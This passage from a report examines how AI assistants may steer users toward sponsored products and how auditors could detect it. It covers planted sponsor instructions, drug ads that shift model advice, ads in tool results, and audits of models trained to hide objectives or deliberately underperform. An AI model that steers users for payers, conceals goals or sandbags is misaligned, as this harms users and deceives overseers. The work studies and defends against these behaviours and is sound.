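Larger or newer models aren't reliably better for the user. In Wu and colleagues' first experiment, larger Claude and Gemini models recommended the sponsored flight much less often than smaller ones, but larger Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama models recommended it more often. Maier and colleagues tested two Qwen models released in February and April 2026, which chose the sponsored flight in 81% and 73% of trials.

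The general result has replicated, but the exact rates vary. Maier and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 recommended the sponsored flight in 61% of trials, which they describe as close to the original result. They read the original baseline of about 0.85 as a log-odds score, equivalent to 70%, but Wu and colleagues report their baselines as probabilities, so the gap is about 24 points rather than 9. Part of the gap may come from differences between the two tests, since the original baseline comes from the experiment with stated wealth and commissions.

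### Asking for a table

Maier and colleagues also tested four short messages that a user could add to the request. The most effective one, about 20 words long, asked for a neutral comparison table first. It cut recommendations of the sponsored flight from 46.9% to 1.0% on the open-weight models and from 53.0% to zero on the two OpenAI models.

A likely reason is that a language model bases each part of a reply on what it has already written. Once a table shows two similar flights at $1,350 and $600, recommending the first would be inconsistent with the table. Some replies may also have stopped at the table and recommended nothing, which would lower the rate too. Either way, the user sees the comparison that an assistant normally makes out of view. A table also leaves little room for the doubts and flat descriptions that predicted people's choices in the e-book experiment.

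The test was easy for this defence because there were only two flights and the model had both prices. A real shopping assistant also chooses which products go into the table, and users can't see what it left out. Those who habitually trust the first answer are also the least likely to ask for a table. An assistant could include one by default, but an operator paid by sponsors has little reason to set it up that way.

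A table is also little help to someone who shouldn't take a payday loan from any lender. Maier and colleagues think only safety training can address that case.

### Drug ads without an instruction

In all of these tests, the operator asked the model to favour someone, but a study by Omar and colleagues, published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in November 2026, included no such request. Shryock (2026), in *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads*, reports that the researchers tested 12 models, from companies including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, on 33 clinical cases written by physicians. Sometimes a real, clearly labelled drug advertisement came just before the case. The ad raised the share of replies choosing the advertised drug from 35% to 47.6%.

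Jeannot (2026) breaks the result down by company in *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude*. The ad raised the share by more than 20 percentage points for each of the three Gemini models and by 3 to 18 points for OpenAI's models. It had no clear effect on the three most advanced Claude models tested. The share went from 0% to 100% in four combinations, including two in which models chose dapagliflozin for heart failure.

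The ads mostly moved choices from one acceptable treatment to another, much as a higher position in the digital library helped articles that were already relevant. They didn't clearly increase recommendations for unproven supplements or plainly inferior drugs. Models mentioned the ad in only 29.9% of written replies, ranging from 5% for GPT-4.1 to 56% for Claude Opus 4.6. They repeated 52.7% of the ad's arguments when they chose the advertised drug and 19.4% when they didn't.

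A doctor reading these replies one by one might find nothing wrong with them, because the ad's influence appears only when someone runs the same case with and without it. The researchers recommend that developers make this comparison. The researchers tested one ad and one question per conversation and didn't measure whether the replies changed what doctors prescribed or patients asked for.

The drug study is a good reason to keep ads separate from the system that writes the answers, as ChatGPT's design is meant to do. It shows that a labelled ad that reaches the model can change its advice even if nobody tells the model to promote anything.

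A model can still be biased when ads are kept away from it. *When AI Recommends a Drug, Marketing May Be Calling the Shots* (Wanjek, 2026) describes a study in which five models favoured familiar drug brands over alternatives with the same active ingredient. In a simulation, their choices would have substantially raised costs for patients, insurers or governments.

### When the assistant also does the buying

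A traveller who gets a bad recommendation can still look at the price and say no, just as Expedia's customers could read a hotel's page before they paid. An agent that buys on the user's behalf can complete the purchase without giving the user that chance.

Suppose someone tells an agent to book a flight to Mumbai for no more than $1,500. The agent compares flights and buys a $1,350 ticket for the right day. The receipt doesn't show that a $600 flight was also available. If the agent behaved like Grok 4.1 Fast in the first experiment, it would buy the more expensive ticket for 83% of users, whereas an adviser would only have suggested it.

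The agent could ask for approval first, but the approval screen may show only the flight it has chosen. People may also click through familiar requests without reading them, as the software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* described. A user who finds the cheaper flight after the purchase may have to pay a cancellation fee, so checking then is less useful than checking beforehand.

Agents can also have position biases. *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) cites controlled experiments in which sponsored tags, list positions and promotional wording changed which products and tools agents chose. In a simulated marketplace that Microsoft built in 2025, shopping agents tended to accept the first offer they received. If real agents do the same, a seller could win customers by replying faster than its competitors instead of charging less. A user who accepted the agent's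 first answer would then get the first seller's offer, and neither the agent nor the user would have compared prices.

Ads can also reach an agent through its tools. Many agents use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for a model to call outside services, such as a shop's catalogue, and read the results. In November 2026, Pouryousef and colleagues examined 101,363 openly accessible MCP endpoints, the addresses at which agents reach these services, and found evidence of ads on 579 (0.57%). On 226 of those, the ads appeared in the results the service returned. On about half of these, whoever ran the service had inserted the ads.

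Most of the ads traceable to the people running a service were affiliate links, which earn them a commission if someone buys. Such a link doesn't prove that money changed the result, since the same product might have come up anyway. But many services matched their ads to the request. On average, a question about buying a product brought up substantially different ads from a plain question about the same product.

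On a web page, people see an ad and its label together. With MCP, both arrive as text for the model, and the user sees only what the model puts in its reply. Just 9.3% of the ads carried an explicit sponsored label. If agents passed these labels on as rarely as the models in the drug study mentioned the ad, users would see a label for about 3 in every 100 ads. Pouryousef and colleagues propose a standard tag for every paid item, so that the app itself could display the label, whatever the model wrote.

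Ads in MCP results are still rare, although the count leaves out services that require a login and doesn't measure how often agents use the services that carry ads.

### What a deployed assistant does

Planted instructions show what a model would do if a company asked it to favour a sponsor, but not that any company has asked. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that shoppers don't normally use APIs, the interfaces through which software sends requests to a model, and argue that researchers should study product recommendations on the websites people use. A finished product may search the web, remember the user and carry other instructions, all of which could change its recommendations.

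The tests could also understate what a determined company could do. Wu and colleagues tested only a mild written instruction. A company could adjust the wording until it worked, or train the model to favour a sponsor.

*Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026) describes rampant speculation among users who think they have seen paid placements in ChatGPT's replies. Suspicion alone is weak evidence, because some of the e-book shoppers also reported bias when their assistant had described every book neutrally. Pouryousef and colleagues cite an audit that found ChatGPT displays its ads below the reply, separate from the text the model writes.

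*Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots*, a review of research on medical information, found two studies of commercial structure or repeated brand choices in consumer health. Neither showed systematic commercial steering. None of this is a documented case of a consumer assistant secretly favouring a paying sponsor.

There is better evidence that models favour particular companies even when no sponsor is involved. The review cites a study in which seven models that write code consistently preferred certain providers and sometimes replaced a service the user had specified without telling the user. In another study, AI products affiliated with a model's owner ranked about 0.2 places higher than their benchmark results justified, equivalent to moving up one place in every fifth list. A user would be very unlikely to notice this.

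## Audits from outside: what repeated queries and volunteer panels can show

An auditor who finds that ChatGPT names a certain brand of kettle in 25% of its replies can't show drift without a baseline, such as the brand's share three months earlier, and a way to judge whether the kettle is a good choice for the user. If the brand's share rose from 20% because the maker cut the price by a third, users are better off.

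### Three ways to judge a recommendation

The simplest standard is that an offer is worse if the same item is available for less on the same terms. For example, an assistant might link to a kettle for $45 when another shop sells the identical model for $39, with the same delivery time and returns policy. Differences in taste can't justify the more expensive offer. A program could check thousands of such links a day and report any increase in how often the assistant picks the more expensive offer. Tests with planted instructions come close to this standard. In the experiment that Maier and colleagues repeated, the sponsored flight cost roughly twice as much as a similar one.

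But this standard can't compare two different kettles, and a manufacturer that paid for recommendations would want people to buy its kettle instead of a competitor's. To compare them, an auditor can ask experts to rank the options before they see the assistant's choice. If the assistant's first pick was second on the experts' list in March and fourth in September, its advice has got worse by their standard.

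Hiding the assistant's choice matters because people tend to adopt a verdict they have already seen. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) asked 71 people to provoke failures in shopping assistants, with and without help from other AI systems. With help, their average success rate rose from 4.0% to 14.2%, but they often accepted the AI's assessments and draft reports with little change.

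The experts would also need to do their own testing and keep the results private, because an assistant could match a published ranking by copying it, along with any bias from the reviewers' commissions. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues estimate that news and review sites made up 57% of the domains ChatGPT displayed with its product advice. Private tests are expensive and go out of date as new models appear. Experts may also value a steel body when most buyers just want a cheap kettle.

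The third standard is what users think later. After three months, a kettle's owner knows whether it leaks, but not how a different kettle would have worked out. The auditor would have to show the owner the alternatives, with prices, and ask which one they would choose now. Ratings that users give right after a reply come too early to capture this later judgment.

An auditor could monitor prices all the time and pay experts only when a brand's share changes. Users' later judgements are most useful for novels or hotels, where an expert can't say what someone will enjoy. None of the three standards works well for political opinions. An auditor could report that an assistant's answers about a tax had moved to the left, but not that they had become worse for the user.

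### The same 117 questions, three times each

The most direct way to look for drift is to ask the same questions at intervals and compare the replies. The September 2026 audit by Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, from universities in Maastricht, Utrecht and Zurich, covers only one moment, so it can't show drift. It could serve as the first round of such a comparison, and it shows how hard the comparison would be.

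The researchers searched two public collections of real chatbot conversations and found 2,528 requests for buying advice. They selected 117 about physical products, leaving out very specific questions and those tied to a place. They submitted each question three times through each of five routes: the ChatGPT and Gemini websites, the OpenAI and Google APIs, and Google Search with its AI Overviews. Of the 1,755 submissions, 1,536 produced an answer. Nearly all the rest were Google searches that showed no usable AI Overview.

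On the ChatGPT and Gemini websites, each request used a new browser profile without a login, so a user's history couldn't explain differences between replies. The researchers measured how similar two replies were with this formula:

overlap = products in both replies ÷ products in either reply

When ChatGPT answered the same question again, usually two or three hours later, the products in its two answers had an average overlap of 0.178. Two lists of five products have an overlap of 0.11 if they share one product and 0.25 if they share two. The average was 0.287 for Gemini and 0.421 for AI Overviews. These figures are a little too low, because the researchers counted "iPhone 14" and "Apple iPhone 14" as different products. Even so, two ChatGPT replies to the same question differed from each other about as much as a ChatGPT reply differed from an AI Overview.

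An auditor who asked ChatGPT to recommend a phone once in June and once in September, and got two different phones, would therefore learn almost nothing. ChatGPT was more consistent in whether it stated a first-person preference. It did so in 79% of the replies that recommended a product, and its three replies to the same question differed on this for only 21% of the questions. An auditor might notice a change in how strongly ChatGPT endorses products sooner than a change in which products it names.

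The audit also tested whether researchers could query ChatGPT through its API instead of the website, which would let them choose the model and send thousands of queries cheaply. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues sent each ChatGPT question to the API within 0.3 seconds of the website's answer. The two replies shared on average only 12% of their source domains, compared with 26% for two replies from the website. The API cited manufacturers such as Nvidia and Asus more often, while the website cited more technology magazines. The website didn't show which model had answered, so the researchers couldn't tell whether a different model caused the gap.

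Auditors who want to know what shoppers see therefore have to use the websites, which is slower. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) limited its queries to 150 every three hours to avoid burdening the providers. It warns that a platform's terms of service may restrict automated browsing, even for research.

### How many replies an auditor needs

Because replies vary so much, an auditor has to compare a brand's share over many of them. The usual formula for the number of independent replies in each period is

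n = 7.85 × [p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

p₁ is the brand's share before the change and p₂ is its share afterwards. With the figure 7.85, the auditor has an 80% chance of detecting a real change and a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed. For a rise from 20% to 25%, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.1875) ÷ 0.0025, or about 1,090 replies per period.

Replies to the same question aren't independent, though, because an assistant that names a brand once is more likely to name it when asked again. If auditors ask each question m times and the correlation between the replies is ρ, they must multiply n by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ. With three repeats and a correlation of 0.5, this doubles n to about 2,180 replies to 727 different questions.

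A correlation of 0.5 between repeated answers to the same question is realistic. *GEOHunter* (2026) studied whether assistants such as DeepSeek named a marketing network's clients. The assistants named them in 52% of answers, and all three runs of the same question agreed 71% of the time, which implies a correlation of about 0.6.

The table shows how quickly the numbers grow as the changes get smaller. The last column is calculated for one automated setup that sends 150 queries every three hours, day and night.

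| Change in the brand's share | Independent replies per period | Replies if auditors ask each question three times | Time to collect them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% to 30% | 290 | 580 | 12 hours |
| 20% to 25% | 1,090 | 2,180 | 2 days |
| 20% to 22% | 6,510 | 13,000 | 11 days |
| 20% to 21% | 25,600 | 51,200 | 43 days |

A monthly audit of this size would not detect a provider that tilted its answers by one percentage point. One point is small for any single user, but among a million people asking about kettles, it would change the recommendation for 10,000.

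The doubling applies if auditors choose new questions for each period. If they reuse the old ones, they can compare each question with itself, so differences between questions cancel out. In the best case, where only the steering changes, about 545 replies per period would be enough to detect the rise from 20% to 25%. The September audit sent 351 requests by each route. A second round of the same size could reliably detect a rise from 20% to about 33% with new questions or, in the best case, to about 26% with the same questions.

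If auditors reuse questions, a provider could learn which ones they are and give them special treatment. Auditors could keep a fixed set private and add some new questions each time.

Auditors have to decide in advance which brands to watch. An auditor who tests 100 brands every month at the 5% level will get about five alarms a month even if nothing has changed. A stricter threshold would reduce these false alarms but require more replies to detect a real change.

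### Changing only the name

Even a real rise in a brand's share doesn't show whether the assistant favours the brand or the product has improved. Auditors can separate the two explanations by using pairs of queries that differ in one feature.

Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026), in *The Popular Get More Popular*, gave four models a shopping question and five product pages to rank. On one page they changed the brand and product names, along with details such as the web address, and left every other word the same. They used 24 questions about insurance, travel, sport, and fashion and beauty, and varied the order of the pages so that position couldn't explain the results.

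With its real brand and product names, the page ranked 3.21 on average, where 1 is best. With invented names, it fell to 3.65. A real but little-known brand ranked 0.19 places better than an invented one, but a famous brand had no clear advantage over a little-known one. Rewriting the page to be more appealing without changing any facts moved it by only about 0.02 places.

Monaco and colleagues' standard, "equal rank at equal content", concerns fairness to sellers, and an assistant can violate it without harming users. Someone buying travel insurance may have good reason to prefer a company that appeared in the model's training data. The assistant's preference for such a company may also come from that data alone.

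An auditor looking for drift would repeat the test. If the advantage of one company's name grew from 0.2 places to 0.8 after it began to advertise, while other companies' names gained nothing, an improvement described on the page couldn't be the reason, because the page hasn't changed. The auditor would still have to rule out a model update, since a newer model might have read more about the company. Monaco and colleagues also ran this test without web search and supplied the pages themselves, which is far from what a shopper sees.

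In a separate part of the study, the researchers asked 80 questions with and without a short description of the buyer. Among brands with a known website, three search-connected models named the most popular fifth 1.4 to 2.8 times as often as the average brand. Without a description, a brand that people looked up on Google ten times as often as another appeared in 0.98 more answers per 100. When the buyer wanted to spend as little as possible, the figure fell to 0.80. The September audit used bare questions, half of which had eight words or fewer, so it may overstate how much assistants favor famous brands for users whose budget is known.

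### Accounts for people who don't exist

Auditors can also create fake users that differ in age, income or interests, which researchers call sock puppets. A program asks the same questions from each account, and the auditors compare the answers.

*The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads* (August 2026), by Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación, Sorelle Friedler and Danaë Metaxa, is the first large study of this kind on ChatGPT's ads. According to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them*, the researchers created 91 accounts to represent people from neighbourhoods that differ in income and racial makeup. In more than 127,000 conversations, these accounts received 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers.

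Accounts with lower median household incomes were more likely to see ads. The odds of an ad fell by about 2% for every extra $1,000, so a difference of $10,000 would lower them by about 18%. The researchers found no significant link with race, but they warn that the sample was too small to settle this. There were thousands of conversations but only 91 accounts, and a comparison between groups of users depends largely on the number of accounts.

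The study doesn't show that OpenAI aims ads at poorer people. Advertisers may have chosen those audiences, or the invented users' conversations may have differed in ways that attracted more ads. The study also measured only the ads. To look for steering, auditors would have to compare the replies and check whether richer users got more expensive recommendations for the same question.

An invented user is only as realistic as the details the auditors think to include. *From Scroll to Sale* (2026), a similar audit of TikTok, used the price of the phone as a stand-in for income. A real person with an expensive phone would also have years of purchases and searches. Cox (2026) reports in *How ChatGPT Targets Ads To You Based On Your Prompts* that advertisers on ChatGPT can target people by email address, phone number or a phone's unique identifier. An account with a new email address won't be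 on any shop's customer list, so it would miss those ads.

### What real users were shown

In one study, 600 volunteers with their own histories and usual settings put 12 questions to ChatGPT, Claude and Google's AI search, and sent in 2,961 replies. Search Engine Journal's *AI Recommendations Change With Nearly Every Query* reports that ChatGPT and Google's tools each gave the same list of brands less than 1% of the time, and the same list in the same order less than 0.1% of the time.

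How often a brand appeared was much more stable than its position in the list. When 142 people each wrote their own request for headphones for a relative who travels, hardly any two requests were alike, yet Bose, Sony, Sennheiser and Apple each appeared in 55% to 77% of the 994 replies. An auditor can therefore learn something from how often a brand appears, even if users word their questions differently. Position is harder to audit because the order changes almost every time, which makes a single steered list difficult to recognise.

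One of the two researchers helped found a company that sells tools for tracking brands in AI answers. Communicate Online's *AI brand recommendations vary, marketers warned on tracking tools* adds that neither is a data scientist. But the finding that replies vary so much is unlikely to help sell such tools, and it agrees with the September audit.

Volunteers can also share conversations they have already had. For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), 300 people used their right under European data protection law to request their ChatGPT histories, then donated them to the researchers. Each had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. The files record the replies, the dates, the model that wrote each reply and any ratings the user gave. Having the model names solves one problem of the September audit, in which ChatGPT's website didn't name its model. An auditor could also use old histories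 to reconstruct a baseline for a period when nobody was collecting one.

Volunteers' chat histories include personalisation that a logged-out visit would miss. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) examined when ChatGPT saved memories, which are notes about the user for future conversations. It found memories from 1,058 conversations with 65 of the 80 participants. If a memory led ChatGPT to steer one person, only an audit of the replies that person received could show it.

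Volunteers in a panel each ask different questions, and nobody knows what ChatGPT would have told them without its memory of them. A better panel could combine both methods by having volunteers ask an assigned question from their own accounts while a program asks it from a new account with no history. If the hotels recommended to the volunteers cost $20 more on average, personalisation would be the likely cause. The auditor would then have to find out whether those volunteers wanted better hotels.

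People who share their conversations may also differ from those who don't. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) compared 237 people who donated their Character.AI conversations with participants who declined. Donors were more likely to be single, had used chatbots for longer and had shared more about themselves with the chatbots. The researchers corrected for such differences statistically, but only for traits they had measured. A shopping panel might attract people who are already suspicious of the assistant and check its answers more than most users do.

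### When a company starts paying

If advertising influences answers, companies that begin to advertise should appear in them more often. Auditors can test this by comparing those companies with similar ones that don't advertise:

estimated effect = change for new advertisers − change for the others

Suppose 40 companies start buying ads in June, and their average share of replies rises from 20% to 26%. If the average share of 40 similar companies that don't advertise rises from 20% to 24%, the estimated effect of advertising is 2 percentage points. The other 4 points come from something that affected both groups, such as a new model that names more brands per reply. Detecting a 2-point effect would take more replies than the table lists for a change of that size, because both groups' figures are uncertain.

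The test would check companies' claims about themselves. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) reviewed company policies in May 2026 and found no publicly documented system with an open auction for places inside the written reply. If OpenAI keeps its promise of independent answers, the estimated effect should be close to zero.

A snapshot can't replace a comparison of replies from before and after a company buys ads. SE Ranking's *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries* reports that in 96.37% of ad placements, the reply didn't cite the advertiser as a source. That is mildly reassuring, but the 3.63% citation rate could be higher or lower than the rate for the same companies before they paid. An assistant can also recommend a company without citing its website.

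Some of the data for a proper comparison may already exist. The software company Writesonic tracks its customers' prompts every day, and *ChatGPT Ads Went From 0.03% to 14% Overnight* (Garg, 2026) reports that the share of ChatGPT replies with ads rose from 0.03% to 14.12% on 26 May. In the United States it reached 47.7%. Anyone who saved the text of such replies through the spring has a record from before and after the increase.

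Timing alone can mislead, though. *ChatGPT Changed Their Algorithm 46 Days Before Announcing Ads* (2026), by the marketing agency Seer Interactive, reports that the visibility of the agency's clients in ChatGPT began to change on 1 December, before OpenAI announced ads on 16 January. The agency called this a smoking gun. OpenAI may have been preparing for ads, but it may equally have released a new model or changed how ChatGPT searches the web.

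Companies also choose when to advertise, often timing ads to a product launch or a wider campaign. The marketing network in *GEOHunter* publishes web pages for assistants to find. In the study's pilot, answers named the client 59% of the time when at least one cited page named it, and 15% of the time otherwise. A company that bought ads and pages like these in the same month could become more prominent in ChatGPT's replies without any help from OpenAI.

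OpenAI introduced ads in some countries before others, which gives auditors a partial way to separate the effect of advertising from that of new web pages. Ads reached Britain and Japan before most of Europe, so auditors with saved replies could check whether American advertisers gained more prominence in replies in countries that already had ads than in those that didn't. New web pages should affect countries with the same language in similar ways, whereas an effect of advertising should appear first where the ads do. Few countries without ads remain for a new comparison. Auditors could also compare plans with and without ads, but the paid plans without ads may use different models.

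### What can still escape

An outside audit that finds nothing rules out only steering that is large enough, and common enough in its sample, to detect. Suppose a provider steered one user in ten, chosen by purchase history, and raised a brand's share among them from 20% to 70%. The average over all users would rise to 25%, which a big random panel could detect, but new accounts would show no rise because they have no purchase history.

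Audits that count brand names can also miss persuasion. In the e-book experiment, assistants steered people largely by describing the other books flatly or attaching warnings to them, which a list of titles wouldn't reveal. Auditors can measure tone, as marketers already do. *Google's AI overviews are 44% more likely to trash your brand* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) compares Google's summaries with ChatGPT in a study of hundreds of millions of prompts. But a negative comment about a bad kettle helps the user, so auditors would have to check whether the assistant mentions the same fault in the kettle it recommends, or swap the two brand names and see whether the warning stays with the product or follows the name.

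Grading the replies can also introduce errors. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues used a language model to label the replies and compared its labels with human ones on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Agreement was 0.78 on whether a reply stated a first-person preference, but only 0.44 on whether it gave one main recommendation with alternatives. If auditors switched to a newer grading model between rounds, they could mistake a change in the grader for a change in the assistant. To avoid this, they would need to save the old replies and grade both rounds with the same model.

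Audits can miss steering on rare topics because their samples may not include them. If steering affected only a subject that makes up one in 1,000 requests, such as funeral insurance, a random sample of 117 questions would have an 11% chance of including at least one about it. Auditors can add subjects where a bad choice would be costly, but they have to guess which ones. The September audit covered only physical products, so it can't show whether users are steered on loans or insurance.

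Innocent changes can also look like steering. An assistant may recommend a phone more often because its maker improved the camera, or because a magazine the assistant often cites reviewed it well. To help narrow down the cause, auditors can ask several assistants the same question. If they all begin to favour the phone, the phone or its reviews probably changed. If only one does, its provider may have updated the model, signed a deal with a new source or accepted money to promote the phone, and the replies could be the same in all three cases.

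Auditors with a few thousand replies can find a moderate change in an assistant's answers without access to the provider's training data or fine-tuning, and they can use an independent ranking to check whether the change made the advice worse. To find out why it happened, they would usually need the provider's records. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, a commentary from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that users can't audit subtle changes to answers without access to OpenAI's training data or fine-tuning, which is true of a single user with a single reply.

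## Audits with inside access: live experiments, records and model comparison

An assistant's provider can switch off the influence of payments for some users and see what the assistant writes when nobody stands to profit from the reply. An outside auditor never sees that reply. The provider also knows what instructions it gave the model and may still have the version of the model from before a change.

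### Shuffling options for real users

A provider could choose 1% of its users at random and, whenever the assistant finds two about equally good products, flip a coin to decide which one it lists first. Suppose experts rate kettles A and B about equal, and the assistant normally lists A first. The results might look like this, with invented numbers:

| | Bought A | Bought B | Bought neither |
|---|---|---|---|
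| A listed first | 60% | 25% | 15% |
| B listed first | 35% | 50% | 15% |

Each kettle sells 25 points better in first place than in second, which is the effect of position. Across both orders, 47.5% of people buy A and 37.5% buy B. Each kettle came first equally often, so that 10-point difference must come from the kettles or from how the assistant describes them. Without the coin flip, the provider would see only the first row and might conclude that people prefer A by 35 points.

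The descriptions have to stay the same when the order changes. An assistant that moves B to the top may also start calling it "my pick", and the e-book experiment suggests that the wording matters more than the order. The provider should vary the order and the endorsement separately, so that some users see A first but B endorsed.

Users lose little by getting either option first, since the two are nearly equal. Expedia took a bigger risk with its randomly ordered hotel lists.

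### Switching off the commercial signals

A second experiment would test whether payments affect the answers. For a random 1% of users, the system that writes replies would receive no information about sponsors, commissions or the provider's own products. Another random 1% would get the normal service. Both groups would see the same kinds of ads below the answer, because differences in the ads could also affect what people buy. A third group with no ads could show how much the ads add to sales.

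If the provider's answers are independent of advertising, the first two groups should get similar recommendations at similar prices. Suppose instead that people with the normal service pay $3 more for a kettle on average, return it just as often and like it no better three months later. Comparing the groups would reveal this loss, which no individual buyer could discover.

The provider can see what people click, but shops hold the data on returns, so the provider would need their help unless people bought through the assistant. Complaints would reveal little, since people rarely complain about a better offer they never saw. The provider would need to survey people later to measure regret, as an outside auditor would.

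A large provider could detect even small differences quickly. A test group of 1% of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users would include 12 million people. If each had one conversation a week and 2% of conversations asked for product advice, the group would make 240,000 requests a week. If a tenth of these led to a purchase the provider could track, the group would produce 24,000 tracked purchases a week. By the same formula as for outside audits, detecting a rise in returns from 10% to 11% takes about 14,750 purchases per group, so one week would be enough.

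This experiment would miss any preference that training has already built into the model. If a provider had rewarded the model for replies that led to purchases from sponsors, the model might keep favouring sponsors even after it stopped receiving information about payments. To test for this, the provider would need to train a second model without that reward, which would cost far more than the experiment. The experiment also can't show how sellers would change their prices if the assistant stopped favouring anyone, because 99% of users would still get the usual recommendations.

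A provider that knew about the audit could also remove any steering from the normal group's answers during the audit. The auditor should therefore assign users to the groups and compare the provider's logs with replies that volunteers saved independently.

Outsiders can run some live experiments without the provider's help. Allcott and colleagues used a browser extension to reverse the order of Bing's results, and Farronato and colleagues used one to hide Amazon's brands. An extension could also reorder the hotels in an assistant's reply, but it couldn't show what the assistant would have written without a sponsor.

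### Consent and cost

Companies regularly test changes on their users without asking each of them. Asking could make an auditor's sample less representative, because people who agree may be more careful shoppers than those who refuse. A notice on each reply could also make people check answers more than they usually do. One compromise is to announce the experiments in general terms and let users opt out. The auditor could also exclude medicines and loans, where a second-best answer might do serious harm, and have an independent ethics board review the plan.

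Switching off commercial signals for some users raises fewer objections than shuffling does. Only users who keep the normal service might lose from steering, and they would have received the same replies without the experiment.

Neither experiment would cost a large provider much money. With ad revenue of $1 billion a year, spread evenly across users, OpenAI would lose about $190,000 a week by removing all ads for 1% of them. The provider may worry more about the findings. If it learned that its answers cost buyers $3 each, regulators and courts could use that result against it, so it has a reason not to run the experiment voluntarily.

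### What the records would show

Explicit instructions to steer users would be the easiest evidence to find. A sentence like the one in Wu and colleagues' flight tests leaves little doubt. But an auditor would need every past version of the instructions, because a provider could remove such a sentence just before an inspection.

The code that selects products for the assistant could also contain evidence. Suppose it ranks hotels with this formula:

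score = relevance to the request + 0.1 × commission

An auditor could set the last term to zero, run the code again and count how many recommendations change.

Training rewards are harder to interpret. An auditor would easily spot a reward for sponsors' sales, but a reward for user satisfaction can also encourage promotion. In Tang and colleagues' experiment, people rated GPT-4o's replies higher when the replies contained unlabelled ads. A provider that trained its next model on such ratings could make that model more promotional, though its records would show only a reward for satisfaction.

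Contracts can show a provider's motives but not the effects on users. If a brand agreed to pay a commission from 1 June, the auditor knows which brand to examine and when, and doesn't have to test 100 brands and sort through the false alarms. But a provider can favour its own products without a contract.

Logs can show steering that isn't in the assistant's instructions. If the logs include everything the model received, an auditor can see whether that included an advertisement or a planted web page before the model replied. The logs may also list the hotels the assistant considered and left out. By comparing logs from users with different purchase histories, the auditor could find steering aimed at a small group.

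Some preferences have no written explanation. A model may favour a brand only because of the text it was trained on, or employees may have agreed on a plan in person and written nothing down. Logs of the model's replies could still show the pattern, but not the reason for it.

Logs also allow an easier test than a live experiment. An auditor could take 10,000 old requests and run each one twice, with and without the sponsor's text, leaving everything else unchanged. The drug-ad study recommended this kind of comparison to developers. No user would see the new replies, so the test raises few consent questions apart from privacy. It would show whether the advice changes, but not whether people would follow it. The provider would need to have saved the search results the model originally used, since web pages change.

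### Looking for hidden preferences in a model

If a preference comes from training, an auditor may have to examine the model itself. In 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic had teams investigate a model with a hidden objective. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) reports that the exercise involved 52 hidden biases in the reward model, the software that scores answers during training. Some teams failed even after tens of hours of work. In another exercise the paper describes, a team had to work out which of five models were deliberately underperforming on which tests, and got only one right.

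*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested automated auditing on 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as promoting itself or being secretly loyal to a country. The researchers had also trained the models not to admit to them. An AI agent questioned each model and then made ten guesses about what it was hiding. With ordinary chat, one of the guesses was right in 35.5% of runs. With the best additional tool, which had another model write many varied texts for the audited model to continue, this rose to 58.0%.

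The agent reliably identified self-promotion through ordinary chat because the self-promotion appeared in normal replies. This is encouraging for audits of crude steering, but a preference that appears only in rare situations would be harder to find.

Tools that read a model's internal activity did worse than the best prompting tools. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on one of the four kinds of model, but some of them made the agent less successful on others. Access to the weights therefore doesn't guarantee success. But the best prompting tool bypassed the usual chat format, which shoppers on a consumer website can't do, so even an audit that relies on prompting needs more access than the public has.

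### Comparing a model with its earlier version

An auditor who also has an earlier version of the model can look for what changed. Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026), in *Distill to Detect*, use the differences between the two versions to make a hidden preference easier to see:

1. They keep the earlier version unchanged and attach a small add-on, with about 4 million adjustable numbers compared with the model's 3 billion.
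2. They give both versions 5,000 everyday requests that have nothing to do with the preference.
3. They train the add-on until the earlier version imitates the suspect model as closely as it can, including the probabilities of words the model didn't choose.
4. They then question the earlier version with its add-on instead of the suspect model.

The add-on is too small to copy every difference, so it mostly copies the strongest consistent one, which in the experiments was the hidden preference. The suspect model showed its preference for the soft drink Fanta mainly when someone asked about drinks, while the version with the add-on mentioned it much more readily.

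The researchers then used two automated auditing tools, Petri and the AuditBench agent, to look for the preference without specifying what it was. Petri holds long test conversations with a model. Each tool ran 30 sessions on each version of the main model, Llama 3.2, and the researchers also tried Petri on a Qwen3 model. The table shows how often the tools found the preference.

| Model and preference | Auditing tool | Suspect model | With the add-on |
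|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Fanta | Petri | 33% | 100% |
| Llama, Fanta | AuditBench agent | 17% | 67% |
| Llama, owls | Petri | 37% | 70% |
| Llama, owls | AuditBench agent | 13% | 30% |
| Qwen3, Fanta | Petri | 8% | 47% |
| Qwen3, owls | Petri | 12% | 40% |

Running many sessions doesn't fully make up for a success rate of 33%, because an auditor who doesn't know the answer can't easily tell which ten of 30 reports are correct. At 100%, every session reports the same preference.

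Larger add-ons did worse. When Talaei and colleagues trained a full copy of the model instead, it acquired an equally strong preference for Fanta, but Petri detected it in only 47% of sessions. They attribute this to the full copy having enough capacity to imitate the hiding as well. The small add-on still worked after they had trained a model further on maths problems, and Petri detected the preference for owls in 28 of 30 sessions.

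These results are promising, but they come from models with 3 or 4 billion parameters and from simple preferences that the researchers planted themselves. Talaei and colleagues think the method works partly because the add-on resembles the way they planted the preferences. A bias that entered a model in another way might be harder to find. They leave political framing for future work, and they cite research showing that someone can make a hidden behaviour provably undetectable.

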